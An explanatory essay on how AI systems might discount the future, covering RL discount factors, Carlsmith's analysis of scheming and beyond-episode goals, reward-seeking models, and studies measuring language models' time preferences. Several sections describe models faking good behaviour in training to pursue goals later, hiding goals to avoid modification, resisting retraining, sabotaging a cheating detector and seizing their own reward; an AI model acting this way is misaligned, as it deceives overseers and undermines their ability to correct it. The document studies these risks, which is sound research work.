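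An AI that can copy itself still has reason to acquire resources early and invest them, and perhaps more reason, since its copies could find more uses for them. People who expect to grow richer have another reason to discount future wealth, which is that each extra dollar will matter less to them, but this doesn't apply to an AI whose goal can never be fully satisfied. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would value its trillionth computer as much as its first if each one produced the same number of new digits.

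### Does a short-sighted chess program discount the future?

People can also seem impatient because they haven't thought ahead, like a buyer who doesn't consider what a water heater will cost to run. Artificial agents have similar limits. For example, a weak chess program that takes a piece offered as bait behaves as if it valued a quick gain above winning the game. People have disagreed about whether to call this discounting.

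The argument that limited search is a form of discounting starts from how chess programs work. A chess program looks at the available moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, until it runs out of time. It then scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good each one is. Anything beyond those positions affects the choice only as far as the formula anticipates it. A weak program may promote a pawn at once because it can't see that waiting would lead to a better promotion later. The later reward gets no weight in its decision, and on this argument that is all discounting means. Every real agent has limited computing power, so every real agent would discount to some degree, and more powerful agents would care more about the future.

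The objection is that chess involves no discounting, because a win in fifty moves counts the same as a win in five. How an agent should use its computing power depends on what it already cares about, so a shortage of computing power can't make it care less about the future. A person may not bother to predict next year because they don't care about it, but they can also care about it and be unable to predict it. An agent short of computing power can also make rougher estimates of the distant future instead of ignoring it.

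Rough estimates also have limits. A machine that can perform only a million operations a second can't work through a game of Go to the 150th move, however much weight it gives that move. It has to limit both how many options it considers and how far ahead it follows them.

Both sides are describing the same behaviour, and a single game won't show whether a program is short-sighted or indifferent. Giving it a faster processor would, because a short-sighted program will start to refuse the bait, while an indifferent one will use the extra speed to grab nearby pieces more efficiently. The two also differ in how they treat their own ignorance. An agent that cares about outcomes it can't foresee has reason to buy more computers, consult better forecasters and keep its options open, while an indifferent agent has no reason to do so.

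Some uncertainty will remain even for a very capable agent. More computing power helps with problems that are hard to calculate, such as chess, where nothing is hidden or random. It helps much less when the outcome depends on chance or on disturbances too small to measure. A more capable AI should therefore have a longer horizon than a weaker one with the same goals, but not an unlimited one.

Chess programs do have one real preference for sooner over later, since they favour checkmate in twenty moves over checkmate in a hundred. This is useful because a program that scored both equally could put off mate again and again.

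The same problem can arise for any agent that expects to last for ever. Suppose an AI plays Go without a break, at three games an hour, and wins 60% of them. It gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. At any time it can stop playing for a week of lessons, which takes 50 points off its score but permanently turns 1% of the games it would still lose into wins. If it doesn't discount future points, another week of lessons is always worthwhile, because the points it gives up are finite and the improvement lasts for ever. It will therefore keep taking lessons and never play again. It will study for about four years before playing if its discount rate is 5% a year, and for nearly six if the rate is 2%.

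This gives designers a reason unrelated to human nature to make an AI discount the future a little. But it is a weak reason for *pure* time preference, because a 2% yearly chance of permanent shutdown would solve the problem equally well. An AI would need pure time preference only if it believed it was certain to run forever.

### Would a fast thinker be impatient?

Electronic circuits switch far faster than brain cells fire, so a future AI might do a year's worth of human thinking in a few hours or less. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers minds a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would experience a year every thirty seconds, and light would seem to it to travel at about the speed of a jet airliner. The post argues that the opportunity cost of expanding into space keeps rising as minds accelerate, and that advanced civilisations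 would instead develop smaller and faster computers.

One of several readers who disagreed objected that the argument seems to assume that a machine able to do a century's thinking in a day would care as little about tomorrow as we do about the next century. This reader thought the discount rate would more naturally depend on how long the machine expected to last and how far ahead it could make useful predictions. The post's author replied that the argument was not meant to tie the discount rate to subjective time, and agreed that expected lifetime was probably a better guide for most agents, though it was hard to show that this must always be true. The author also noted that faster thought would make the returns on new computer hardware seem just as slow as the returns on space travel.

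Other replies questioned whether speed would make waiting unpleasant. An AI could just wait, or switch itself off until something happened. If a mind thought a million times faster, its life might also feel a million times longer to it, and its patience might grow to match. Another objection was that if most fast minds turned inwards but a few did not, those few would end up with the resources of space. So even if the argument were right about the typical fast mind, we could infer little from it about who eventually controls most of the universe.

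The dispute leaves open whether an agent with pure time preference would discount by calendar time or by subjective time, which measures how much thinking it does. The two are practically the same for people but could differ greatly for a fast AI. Suppose an agent thinks 1,000 times faster than a human and has a discount rate of 2% a year. The value it places on a future reward would halve with every 35 years of delay if it discounts by calendar time, but with about every 13 calendar days (35 subjective years) if it discounts by subjective time.

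| Calendar delay | Subjective delay | Value left, discounting by subjective time | Value left, discounting by calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 13 days | 36 years | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 0.00000025% | 98% |
| 35 years | 35,000 years | Effectively nothing | 50% |

On the subjective clock, this agent would care about next month roughly as much as a person with the same 2% rate cares about 83 years from now. It would also promise up to about $400 million next year in return for $1 today, so slower or more patient agents willing to lend to it would soon own everything it had. On the calendar clock, it would discount the next century just as that person does.

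Which clock applies could depend on several things, including what the agent cares about. If it values states of the world, such as the number of trees standing in 2100, its own speed of thought seems irrelevant, since the trees are no further away for an agent that thinks faster. If it values its own experiences and cares less about those that feel more remote, the subjective clock is more natural.

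Philosophers disagree about whether we should measure a mind's well-being by subjective time. Andreas Mogensen's preprint *Welfare and Felt Duration* argues against doing so. *The subject in subjective time* replies that subjective time is real, since all the functions of a mind could run faster or slower, and that it matters for well-being. *Draft amnesty week response to Mogenson on subjective time* outlines the same reply, using the example of simulated human brains running at different speeds. If the reply is right, a pleasant calendar day contains more good for a fast mind than for a slow one. But an agent could accept this and still give equal weight to every date, so the reply doesn't show that fast minds should be impatient.

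The way an AI learns could also determine how patient it is. If a trained agent came to discount its goals per step, as reinforcement learning does with rewards, running it on faster hardware would make it less patient in clock time. At a thousand steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of less than a tenth of a second would halve an outcome's value to the agent.

An agent that discounted rewards by subjective time would also have strange incentives. It could make itself patient about any distant reward by switching itself off until the reward arrived. No subjective time would pass while it was off, so a reward in a thousand years would be worth as much to it as one today. An unexpected upgrade would make it less patient. If it planned to wait 13 days for a reward and its speed then doubled, the rest of the wait would take twice as much subjective time, and it might give up.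 It would have allowed for an upgrade that it knew about in advance.

Most hazards, such as a supernova or a change of government, would come no sooner if an agent thought faster. GPT-5.5's 174 days in ChatGPT would have been 476 subjective years for an agent running at 1,000 times human speed, but the retirement date would have been the same. Errors that build up with each calculation are an exception, because they come sooner as the agent speeds up.

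### Adding the causes together

We can combine the causes of discounting in a simple formula:

effective discount rate = pure time preference + hazard + uncertainty

Hazard here includes the risk that the agent will cease to exist and the risk that a promised reward won't arrive. We can add the three exactly if each acts continuously and independently.

Two invented cases show how widely the result can vary. The first AI has a pure time preference of 5% a year, dislikes risk, and must remain in service to achieve its goal. Its average service life is 14 months, so its hazard rate is 86% a year. The second AI has no pure time preference and cares only that its goal keeps influencing the world, through successors if necessary.

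| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 5% | 0% |
| Hazard | 86% | 0.1% |
| Uncertainty | 4% | 0.1% |
| Effective discount rate | 95% a year | 0.2% a year |
| Time for value to halve | 9 months | About 350 years |
| Value left after ten years | 1/13,000 | 98% |

Nine-tenths of the first AI's impatience comes from the possibility that it will be retired. If it stopped caring which model did the work and expected its successors to share its goal, its hazard rate could fall to 0.1% and its effective rate to about 9%. Its half-life would then rise from nine months to nearly eight years, even though its pure time preference and the developer's plans stayed the same.

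These figures assume calendar time. If the first AI thought 1,000 times faster than a human and applied its 5% pure time preference to subjective years, that preference alone would halve the value of an outcome for every five calendar days of delay, and retirement would hardly matter by comparison.

An observer could also use the formula to look for pure time preference, by estimating the hazards and uncertainty an AI faces, calculating how steeply it should discount because of them, and comparing the result with its choices. Any remaining impatience might be pure time preference, but it might also come from limited foresight or from the AI's worry about a risk the observer didn't account for.

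The formula leaves out what an agent can do with a resource while it waits. The second AI would value an outcome in a hundred years at 82% of the same outcome today, but it might still want as many computers as possible this year because it could use them to build more.

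## Does training produce agents that care about the short or the long term?

The hazards an AI faces depend on its circumstances, but any pure time preference it has would probably come from training. Reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, γ, but this is part of the training algorithm, not the agent's own attitude to time. An agent can leave training with goals that cover a much shorter or longer period than γ implies.

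### What the discount factor does in training

γ affects how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action. The agent itself never has to know γ, and once training ends, γ has no further role.

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot with a discount factor γ that halves the value of a reward for every ten minutes of delay. The robot will learn to take quick routes. It might do so because it wants each parcel to arrive soon, because it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible over its whole life, or out of habit, without wanting anything. Training reinforces all three equally if they lead to the same routes.

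γ still affects what an agent learns to do. OpenAI Five was a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and it beat the world champions in 2019. It chose an action about every 0.133 seconds. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced its training algorithm, PPO, was half a second.

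*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same setting as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step. The half-life is about 69% of this horizon. Over the whole project, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a γ of 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to the 840-second horizon. The last column below shows how much weight each setting gives, at the start of a 45-minute game, to a reward for winning it.

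| OpenAI Five setting | γ per step | Half-life | Weight on a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the 2018 run | 0.998 | 46 seconds | Effectively nothing |
| Starting agent in a 2019 experiment | 0.9993 | About 2 minutes | 0.00003% |
| End of the 2018 run | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| Longest horizon | 0.99984 | Nearly 10 minutes | 4% |

In the 2019 experiment, OpenAI took a skilled agent with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing gains, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes). The agent had evidently learned to take actions whose benefits came minutes later, even though the algorithm traced its calculations back through only about two seconds of play at a time. This was possible because the algorithm used a learned estimate of future reward to credit a good move before the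 reward arrived. But the higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent became more patient. It may just have learned more about which moves lead to a win.

### Language models and a discount factor of one

Developers rarely discount at all when they train language models by reinforcement. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A step here is one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the model often gets a single reward R at the end, for example for a correct answer. If the answer has T tokens, the algorithm credits the choice made after t tokens with

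γ^(T − t − 1) × R

With a γ of 0.999, the first token of a correct 10,000-token answer would receive about 0.005% of the reward. Setting γ to 1 gives every token full credit. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that training then doesn't penalise long answers relative to short ones.

Other settings can look like discounting or have a similar effect. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used a γ of 1 but set another parameter, λ, to 0.95. λ controls how much the algorithm relies on its own estimates of future reward instead of the rewards that actually followed, and it doesn't make late rewards less valuable. According to the paper, a common penalty for drifting from the original model can discourage long answers even when γ is 1, because it accumulates with every token.

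Some researchers have lowered γ on purpose. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four language models with and without discounting, and found that discounting shortened their answers while preserving accuracy. When the discounting was too steep, the answers became shorter but less accurate. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), lowering γ on the reward for correctness made a model switch between approaches more often, abandoning any that didn't seem to work immediately.

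This behavior looks like impatience, and it shows that the training discount can change how an agent behaves. But the model had learned how to use tokens on a problem, so we can infer little about how it would choose between money this year and money next year, the kind of choice researchers study with questionnaires.

Even with a γ of 1, training has a finite time horizon, because it gives full weight to everything up to the end of the answer and ignores anything after that. This doesn't settle whether the model cares about what happens afterwards.

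### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He estimates about a 25% chance of this if developers use ordinary methods to train a somewhat better-than-human AI on varied, long tasks, and the AI pursues goals coherently and understands its own training. An AI that cared only about the period whose outcomes its training rewards would have no reason to scheme, so Carlsmith has to define that period carefully.

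His "incentivized episode" is the time after an action during which its consequences can affect how training updates the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and it may last only minutes. A goal about outcomes after the incentivized episode is a "beyond-episode goal". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit developers find natural to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

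Training rewards a language model for preparing to predict later tokens as well as for predicting the next one, even though each prediction might seem to be an episode of its own. This is because some of the calculations the model performs for one token also feed into its predictions of later ones.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether agents would give up reward now for reward later when the algorithm was supposed to ignore future reward. The agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their past selves. In each round an agent cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on that choice and its previous one.

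| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set γ to zero so that only the immediate reward counted, so an agent trained as intended should have defected.

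Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always defected. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated. One reason is that an agent that has been cooperating starts each round with the benefit of its previous choice, so it can outscore an agent that has been defecting, and population-based training then copies it.

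Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time even though it gave no weight to the next round. It did so only when the agent was given a "memory" of losing half a point by defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The cooperation could last because an agent that switches to defecting gains half a point once and then loses half a point in every further round, so the average for defecting falls until cooperating has the higher average again.

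Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving agents between copies of the game, so that a different agent received the benefit of each cooperative choice. Q-learning agents then never cooperated more than half the time. With population-based training, cooperation fell close to its original level, although agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

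The same method failed in a simulation of a news service, where population-based training produced recommendation systems that predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users whichever training method was used, so it can show how much a training method increases the effect, but not how often the effect occurs in real services.

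These experiments show that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, because another layer of selection can reward what the algorithm ignores. AI developers add such a layer whenever they compare several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith considers that kind of selection much weaker than the direct updates to a model's weights. The experiments also give little evidence about what a capable agent would want. The agents in the population experiments had a single adjustable number, which set how often they defected, and no understanding of episodes or the future.

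### Gold coins over all time

In Carlsmith's main example of a beyond-episode goal, developers train a model to collect gold coins in short episodes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within the episode, or of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If it has no information that other episodes exist, and never has a chance to trade coins now for coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

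Suppose an agent learns to want coins over all time and later realizes it is in training. It may then conclude that it can collect the most coins by performing well until training ends, keeping its goals unchanged, and pursuing coins freely afterwards.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals like this:

- *Goals don't usually come with time limits.* A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and could still want that after the five minutes are up. Making it indifferent after a deadline could take extra work that developers may not know how to do.
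- *A model may not measure time by the calendar.* It might count tokens or simulated steps, while the incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time. A model that learned to finish a job within 100 clicks has learned no rule about how many hours or days those clicks may take.
- *A model might reflect on its goals.* Training could give it a jumble of impulses to collect coins, and on thinking them over it might decide that what it really wants is coins over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future through philosophical reflection, though many reflective people still concentrate on the near term.

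The last reason seems the weakest, since nobody knows whether capable AIs will need to reflect in this way, and Carlsmith himself is sceptical of the comparison with people. The first is stronger, but not every goal about a task extends into the future. A model could care that its answer is honest without caring about anything the answer causes. This would not be a beyond-episode goal, even though it has no deadline or discount rate.

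Carlsmith's argument against beyond-episode goals is that training doesn't directly push a model towards them and will penalise them whenever they reduce the model's reward. For example, the maths model might spend its five minutes writing to the world's mathematicians because it thinks this makes the problem more likely to be solved eventually. It would then fail to solve the problem itself, and training would make such letters less likely. Developers can also deliberately look for these goals by offering a model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and train it to refuse.

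This works best before the model understands its situation. Afterwards, a model that wanted coins over all time might recognize the offer's purpose and refuse it, because accepting would lead training to change its goal. It would then look the same as a model that cared only about the current episode.

A reader of Carlsmith's report raised a more basic objection in a comment. The incentivized episode is defined by which events affect training, and this doesn't determine which goals those events encourage. With good enough tools, developers could look inside a model for signs that it cared about the distant future and reward it immediately when they found them. Every reward would arrive within the episode, yet training would push the model towards a long-term goal. The reader compared this with keeping a number x small, which also keeps x² small even if we only adjust x directly.

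The definition is still usable despite the objection, but we can infer less from it. A lack of direct pressure towards a long-term goal doesn't show that the total pressure is small, because a goal can spread if it is closely connected to something that training rewards. Carlsmith's other point still holds, since a model that openly gives up reward for the sake of the future will score worse than one that doesn't.

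Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen a model's goals because scheming earns more reward. Suppose a model cares only about satisfying its curiosity within the episode, and this sometimes distracts it from its task. If it cared about satisfying its curiosity over centuries, it might work harder at the task to survive training and satisfy its curiosity later. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step normally has to improve the reward. Extending the model's curiosity from five minutes to six probably wouldn't make it a schemer. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out training lengthening a model's goals this way, because training often improves models with billions of weights gradually in ways that nobody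 expected.

### Can an agent think ahead without caring about the future?

Some people expect long-term goals for a different reason. They think such goals come with the ability to plan. One participant in an online discussion argued that the thinking an agent needs to bring about results works for distant results as well as near ones. We don't know how to separate this thinking from caring about the results. The participant claimed that if we searched possible programs for ones that could think about the long term, the first thousand we found would also care about it.

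Another participant imagined, in reply, an AI that wants paperclips as soon as possible. It would choose one paperclip now over a hundred a minute later, no matter how well it understood how to build a factory. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent. The first participant agreed that the agent was possible, but thought it was very unnatural and that creating it would be much harder than choosing a different training objective.

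The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about how often training would produce such an agent. Nobody has searched through the possible programs, so the claim about the first thousand is a guess.

Training a model on long-term tasks may not make it care about the long term. Suppose developers ask a model to design a dam that will last a century, and engineers check the design the same afternoon. To earn its reward, the model has to predict how much silt will collect behind the dam over that century, but it doesn't have to care whether the dam is still standing at the end. A model that cares only about the engineers' approval can earn as much reward as one that cares about the dam, so this training teaches long-range prediction without determining which goal the model acquires.

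A third participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should match reality, for example the rate at which paperclips decay or the rate of interest. That is reasonable for the parts of an effective discount rate that come from hazard or investment opportunities. But pure time preference isn't a prediction, so there is no fact for it to match.

### What changes when tasks get longer?

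METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing rapidly. This shows that models are becoming more capable, but not whether they care about later outcomes. However, developers who want models to do longer tasks may train them on such tasks, which could affect the models' goals.

Training on month-long episodes can punish a model for ignoring anything that happens within the month, but not for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in five trillion years. Carlsmith therefore thinks the basic argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong for a year-long episode as for a five-minute one.

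He nonetheless expects longer episodes to make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would be more used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it would already do much of the thinking that a long-term goal requires. He also suspects that a model would come to care about the indefinite future more easily if it already cared about the next year than if it cared only about the next five minutes. He admits he can't justify this, and "five minutes" doesn't seem a much simpler limit than "a month".

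Longer episodes could be dangerous even if an agent cares about nothing beyond them. An agent that seeks reward within a five-minute episode has little time to do anything ambitious to get it. If the episode lasted a month, the agent would have reason to join an attempt to seize control of its own reward, provided the attempt would bring it more reward within the month.

Developers may also want models to have long-term goals that would take too long to train directly. To teach a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year, they could let it act, wait a year and reward it according to the accounts, but they would need to do this many times. It would be quicker to reward actions immediately if they seem likely to increase next year's profit. If this worked, training episodes lasting minutes would produce a model that cared about next year's profit.

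Such a model might instead learn to impress whoever judges its actions. Or it might learn a long-term goal slightly different from the intended one, because a judge who has to guess at next year's results can't tell similar goals apart. A plan that makes the company successful in three years may look the same today whether or not it also does great harm to outsiders. Of the routes Carlsmith describes, this one seems the most likely to produce a long-term goal, because the developers would be trying to create one.

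Developers could avoid this kind of training by building a long-running agent out of models trained only on shorter tasks. The agent's long-term objective would then come from a user's instructions, and the models inside it might have no long-term goals of their own.

### Do reward-seeking models look beyond the episode?

Recent work asks the same question about models whose goal is reward itself. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it internally represents whatever is grading it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* asks whether models that want reward for its own sake would want it only for the current episode or more widely, for example for every copy with the same weights.

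A model might acquire the wider goal before reinforcement learning begins. People usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often train a consistent character into them. The model could then take "my reward" to mean reward for any copy. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating on rewards, and the model tried to weaken them. Nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode, so the model had nothing to gain there from weakening it. However, the researchers had deliberately created a model that cheated, so its behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary models.

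Training would discourage the wider goal if episodes affected one another. Some developers train models to "confess" by separately rewarding an honest account of the model's behavior in an earlier task. A model that wanted reward in future episodes might hide a successful trick so that its developers wouldn't block it, and would then lose the reward for confessing. Similarly, a model working on shared code might help another copy at the expense of its own score. According to the post, current training mostly lacks such interactions, but they will probably become more common.

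A model under this pressure might lose its wider goal, or it might hide it by earning as much reward as possible in each episode until its developers could no longer change it. The post tentatively gives these probabilities for reward-seeking models in the near future:

| What the model wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, and it protects this goal from training | 25% |
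| Reward beyond the episode, without protecting this goal | 20% |

It favours the current episode partly because it expects near-future models to be poor at protecting their goals and to have an easily altered sense of self. It notes that Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that the model partly identifies with a single running copy. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave open how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place.

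"Beyond-episode" also combines whose reward a model wants with how far into the future it wants it. A model could want reward for the thousands of copies running today and not care at all about next month. The post notes this possibility and adds that such a model wouldn't resist retraining that took effect after its time horizon. The model could cooperate with its other copies and still be very impatient.

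Some models might care about a period even shorter than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "return-on-the-action seekers", which choose each action for the reward that follows from that action alone. Redwood thinks they might be less likely to attempt a takeover than models that seek reward over a whole episode. They might also be equally useful, because the two kinds of model would usually behave in the same way.

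That similarity makes motives hard to identify. As OpenAI points out, a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the strongest reason to expect reward-seeking models to resist further training is that a model may decide to please its overseers now to accomplish something else later. The first problem on the paper's list is whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align.

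One possible test is to offer a model a reward for revealing its own misbehaviour. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept, since it loses nothing if its developers then stop using it, while a model with plans for later has reason to stay silent. But a well-behaved model would also stay silent, because it has nothing to reveal, so silence alone can't distinguish it from one that is scheming for the long term.

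## What do tests of language models show about their time preferences?

We can reason about which goals a model might acquire in training, but that doesn't tell us how patient a particular model is. Researchers have therefore given models the same kind of choice that psychologists give people, between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. They calculate a discount rate from the point at which the model switches from one to the other.

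Six studies from 2024 to 2026 took this approach, and their results conflict. One found models more impatient than people, another found them several times more patient, and a third found that most of the models it tested had no coherent attitude to delay.

### The first measurements

The earliest study, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), tested nine models from 2023 and early 2024. Each model chose between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. One question offered $920 now or $1,000 in a month. A model that takes the $920 gives up a return of 8.7% in one month, equivalent to about 170% a year.

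The researchers asked a model each question 100 times. If it chose an immediate sum half the time, they treated that sum as equivalent to the delayed $1,000. They then fitted a hyperbolic curve and compared the resulting k with the value from a 1991 experiment on people.

Models first had to pass a competence test by valuing the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferring some money later to no money now. Six of the nine failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two sizes of Llama 2 preferred $0 now to some positive sum later, while the smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B valued the money more at some longer delays than at shorter ones. Ross and colleagues conclude that "all LLMs" discount more steeply than people, but this describes only the three models that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

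In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later payment that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that payment was $2,000 for a one-year delay, the delay halved the money's value. They then tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve better described how value fell with delay, leaving out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

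GPT-4o's answers fit the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic curve's fit improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic discount rates fall as delays get longer.

That inference is weak, because the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how steep it is. Suppose, for example, that a hyperbolic agent has a k of 0.1 per month and an exponential agent has a discount rate of 2% a year. The hyperbolic agent values an outcome five years away at 14% of what it would be worth now, while the exponential agent values it at 91%. The hyperbolic agent gives less weight than the exponential agent to outcomes at any time in nearly the next 300 years, and more weight to outcomes after that. To show that larger models care more about the future, researchers would have to compare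 the models' discount rates.

### Do models answer consistently?

A discount rate means little if a model's answers are close to random. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three scores for each model. The first measures how patient the model's choices are, and the second, "reliability", measures whether those choices are coherent. The third, "competency", measures how well the model does on the same kind of task when it has a single, clearly stated objective. Fish, Shephard and colleagues argue that the competence test in *LLM economicus?* was closer to a test of reliability.

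Recent models' answers to questions about patience are stable enough to measure. Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally scored higher on competency and reliability, and the vast majority of recent ones scored high on both. Rewriting the patience questions in 36 ways had little effect on the patience score.

Other researchers found much less stability, though mostly in smaller or older models. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first choice to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to give the number of the first choice where it would prefer to wait.

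This list can't distinguish a patient agent from a fairly impatient one. An agent that switches at the second question prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one, so it discounts a payment by less than 5% for a three-week delay. Losing 5% every three weeks amounts to a discount rate of about 140% a year, so an agent with a rate of 2% a year would give the same answer as one with a rate of 100%. A DeepSeek model once gave a much less patient answer, 7, which implies a rate of at least 14,000% a year.

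Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to play characters, including a man, a woman, a resident of Iran, a finance minister and someone living through a national disaster. In other runs they told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which reason at length before answering, adjusted their choices substantially in the right direction. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to focus on the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave answers so scattered that the researchers compared the two models to random number generators.

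The two reasoning models favoured later payments when playing finance ministers and sooner ones in a disaster scenario. They also favoured later payments when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues take this to mean that the models see themselves as future-oriented. But the models may have been playing the familiar character of a patient AI, just as they played prudent finance ministers.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They offered sums between $6 and $85 at delays of up to 180 days, and randomised the order of the two options. They then estimated how the probability of choosing the later payment depended on the extra delay d and the premium r, which is 0.25 if the later payment is 25% larger:

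P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives exactly one half when the number is zero. Longer delays should make an impatient agent less willing to wait, so b₁ should be negative. Larger premiums should make it more willing, so b₂ should be positive. If b₀ is zero, the agent is indifferent when

r = −(b₁ / b₂) × d

An agent that discounts hyperbolically needs a premium of k times the delay to choose money later over money today, so −b₁ / b₂ corresponds to k.

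This slope was negative for Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights. The model required smaller premiums for longer delays, which no ordinary discount rate can explain. Most of the other models also did not show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays, although letting it reason before answering changed the size of those premiums.

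When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it usually chose correctly between a certain payment and a gamble, taking the gamble when it had the higher expected value. Its trouble with delays therefore doesn't come from a general inability to compare sums of money. Tak and colleagues suggest that models may need training signals that better represent time and opportunity cost.

Coherence seems to improve with capability, as it did in *EconEvals*. Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x across a wide range of outcomes, and found that the chance of such a cycle was below 1% in the largest models. The erratic answers of small models are therefore poor evidence about the most capable ones. But better coherence doesn't show that a capable model has a time preference of its own, because the model could be consistently imitating someone else's.

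### Patient answers and missed deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models the Kirby questionnaire and report that they were more patient than people. The models' values of k were three to eight times lower than the human value of 0.013 per day, or roughly 0.0016 to 0.0043. A model in that range would value $100 today the same as $105 to $113 in thirty days, while a human would need $139. The models' thirty-day trades are still equivalent to interest of about 80% to 340% a year, so they are patient only in comparison with people.

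Reasoning before answering made a model with four billion parameters favour the present more strongly, but it made a model with eight billion parameters more patient. It's hard to say whether the answers given with reasoning or those given without it, if either, reveal a model's preference.

A second test examined whether models could take a deadline into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Waiting for the larger sum would earn a return of about 18% to 40% a year, so without a deadline the choice is a matter of preference. But some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, after which results would not count. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so even a patient agent should choose it.

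Qwen3-4B chose the sum that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended strongly on the order of the options, so the near-even split doesn't simply reflect uncertainty. A model that always chose the first option would also be wrong half the time if each option came first equally often. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

Without a deadline, however, Qwen3-4B kept the same preference when the researchers swapped the options. From that version alone, they might have concluded that the model had dependable time preferences. Its failure with deadlines shows that a stable answer to one question doesn't guarantee sensible choices in a closely related one.

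Of the 30 models tested, only some of the most capable commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. The test measures whether a model can reason about time, so a model with any discount rate could score highly.

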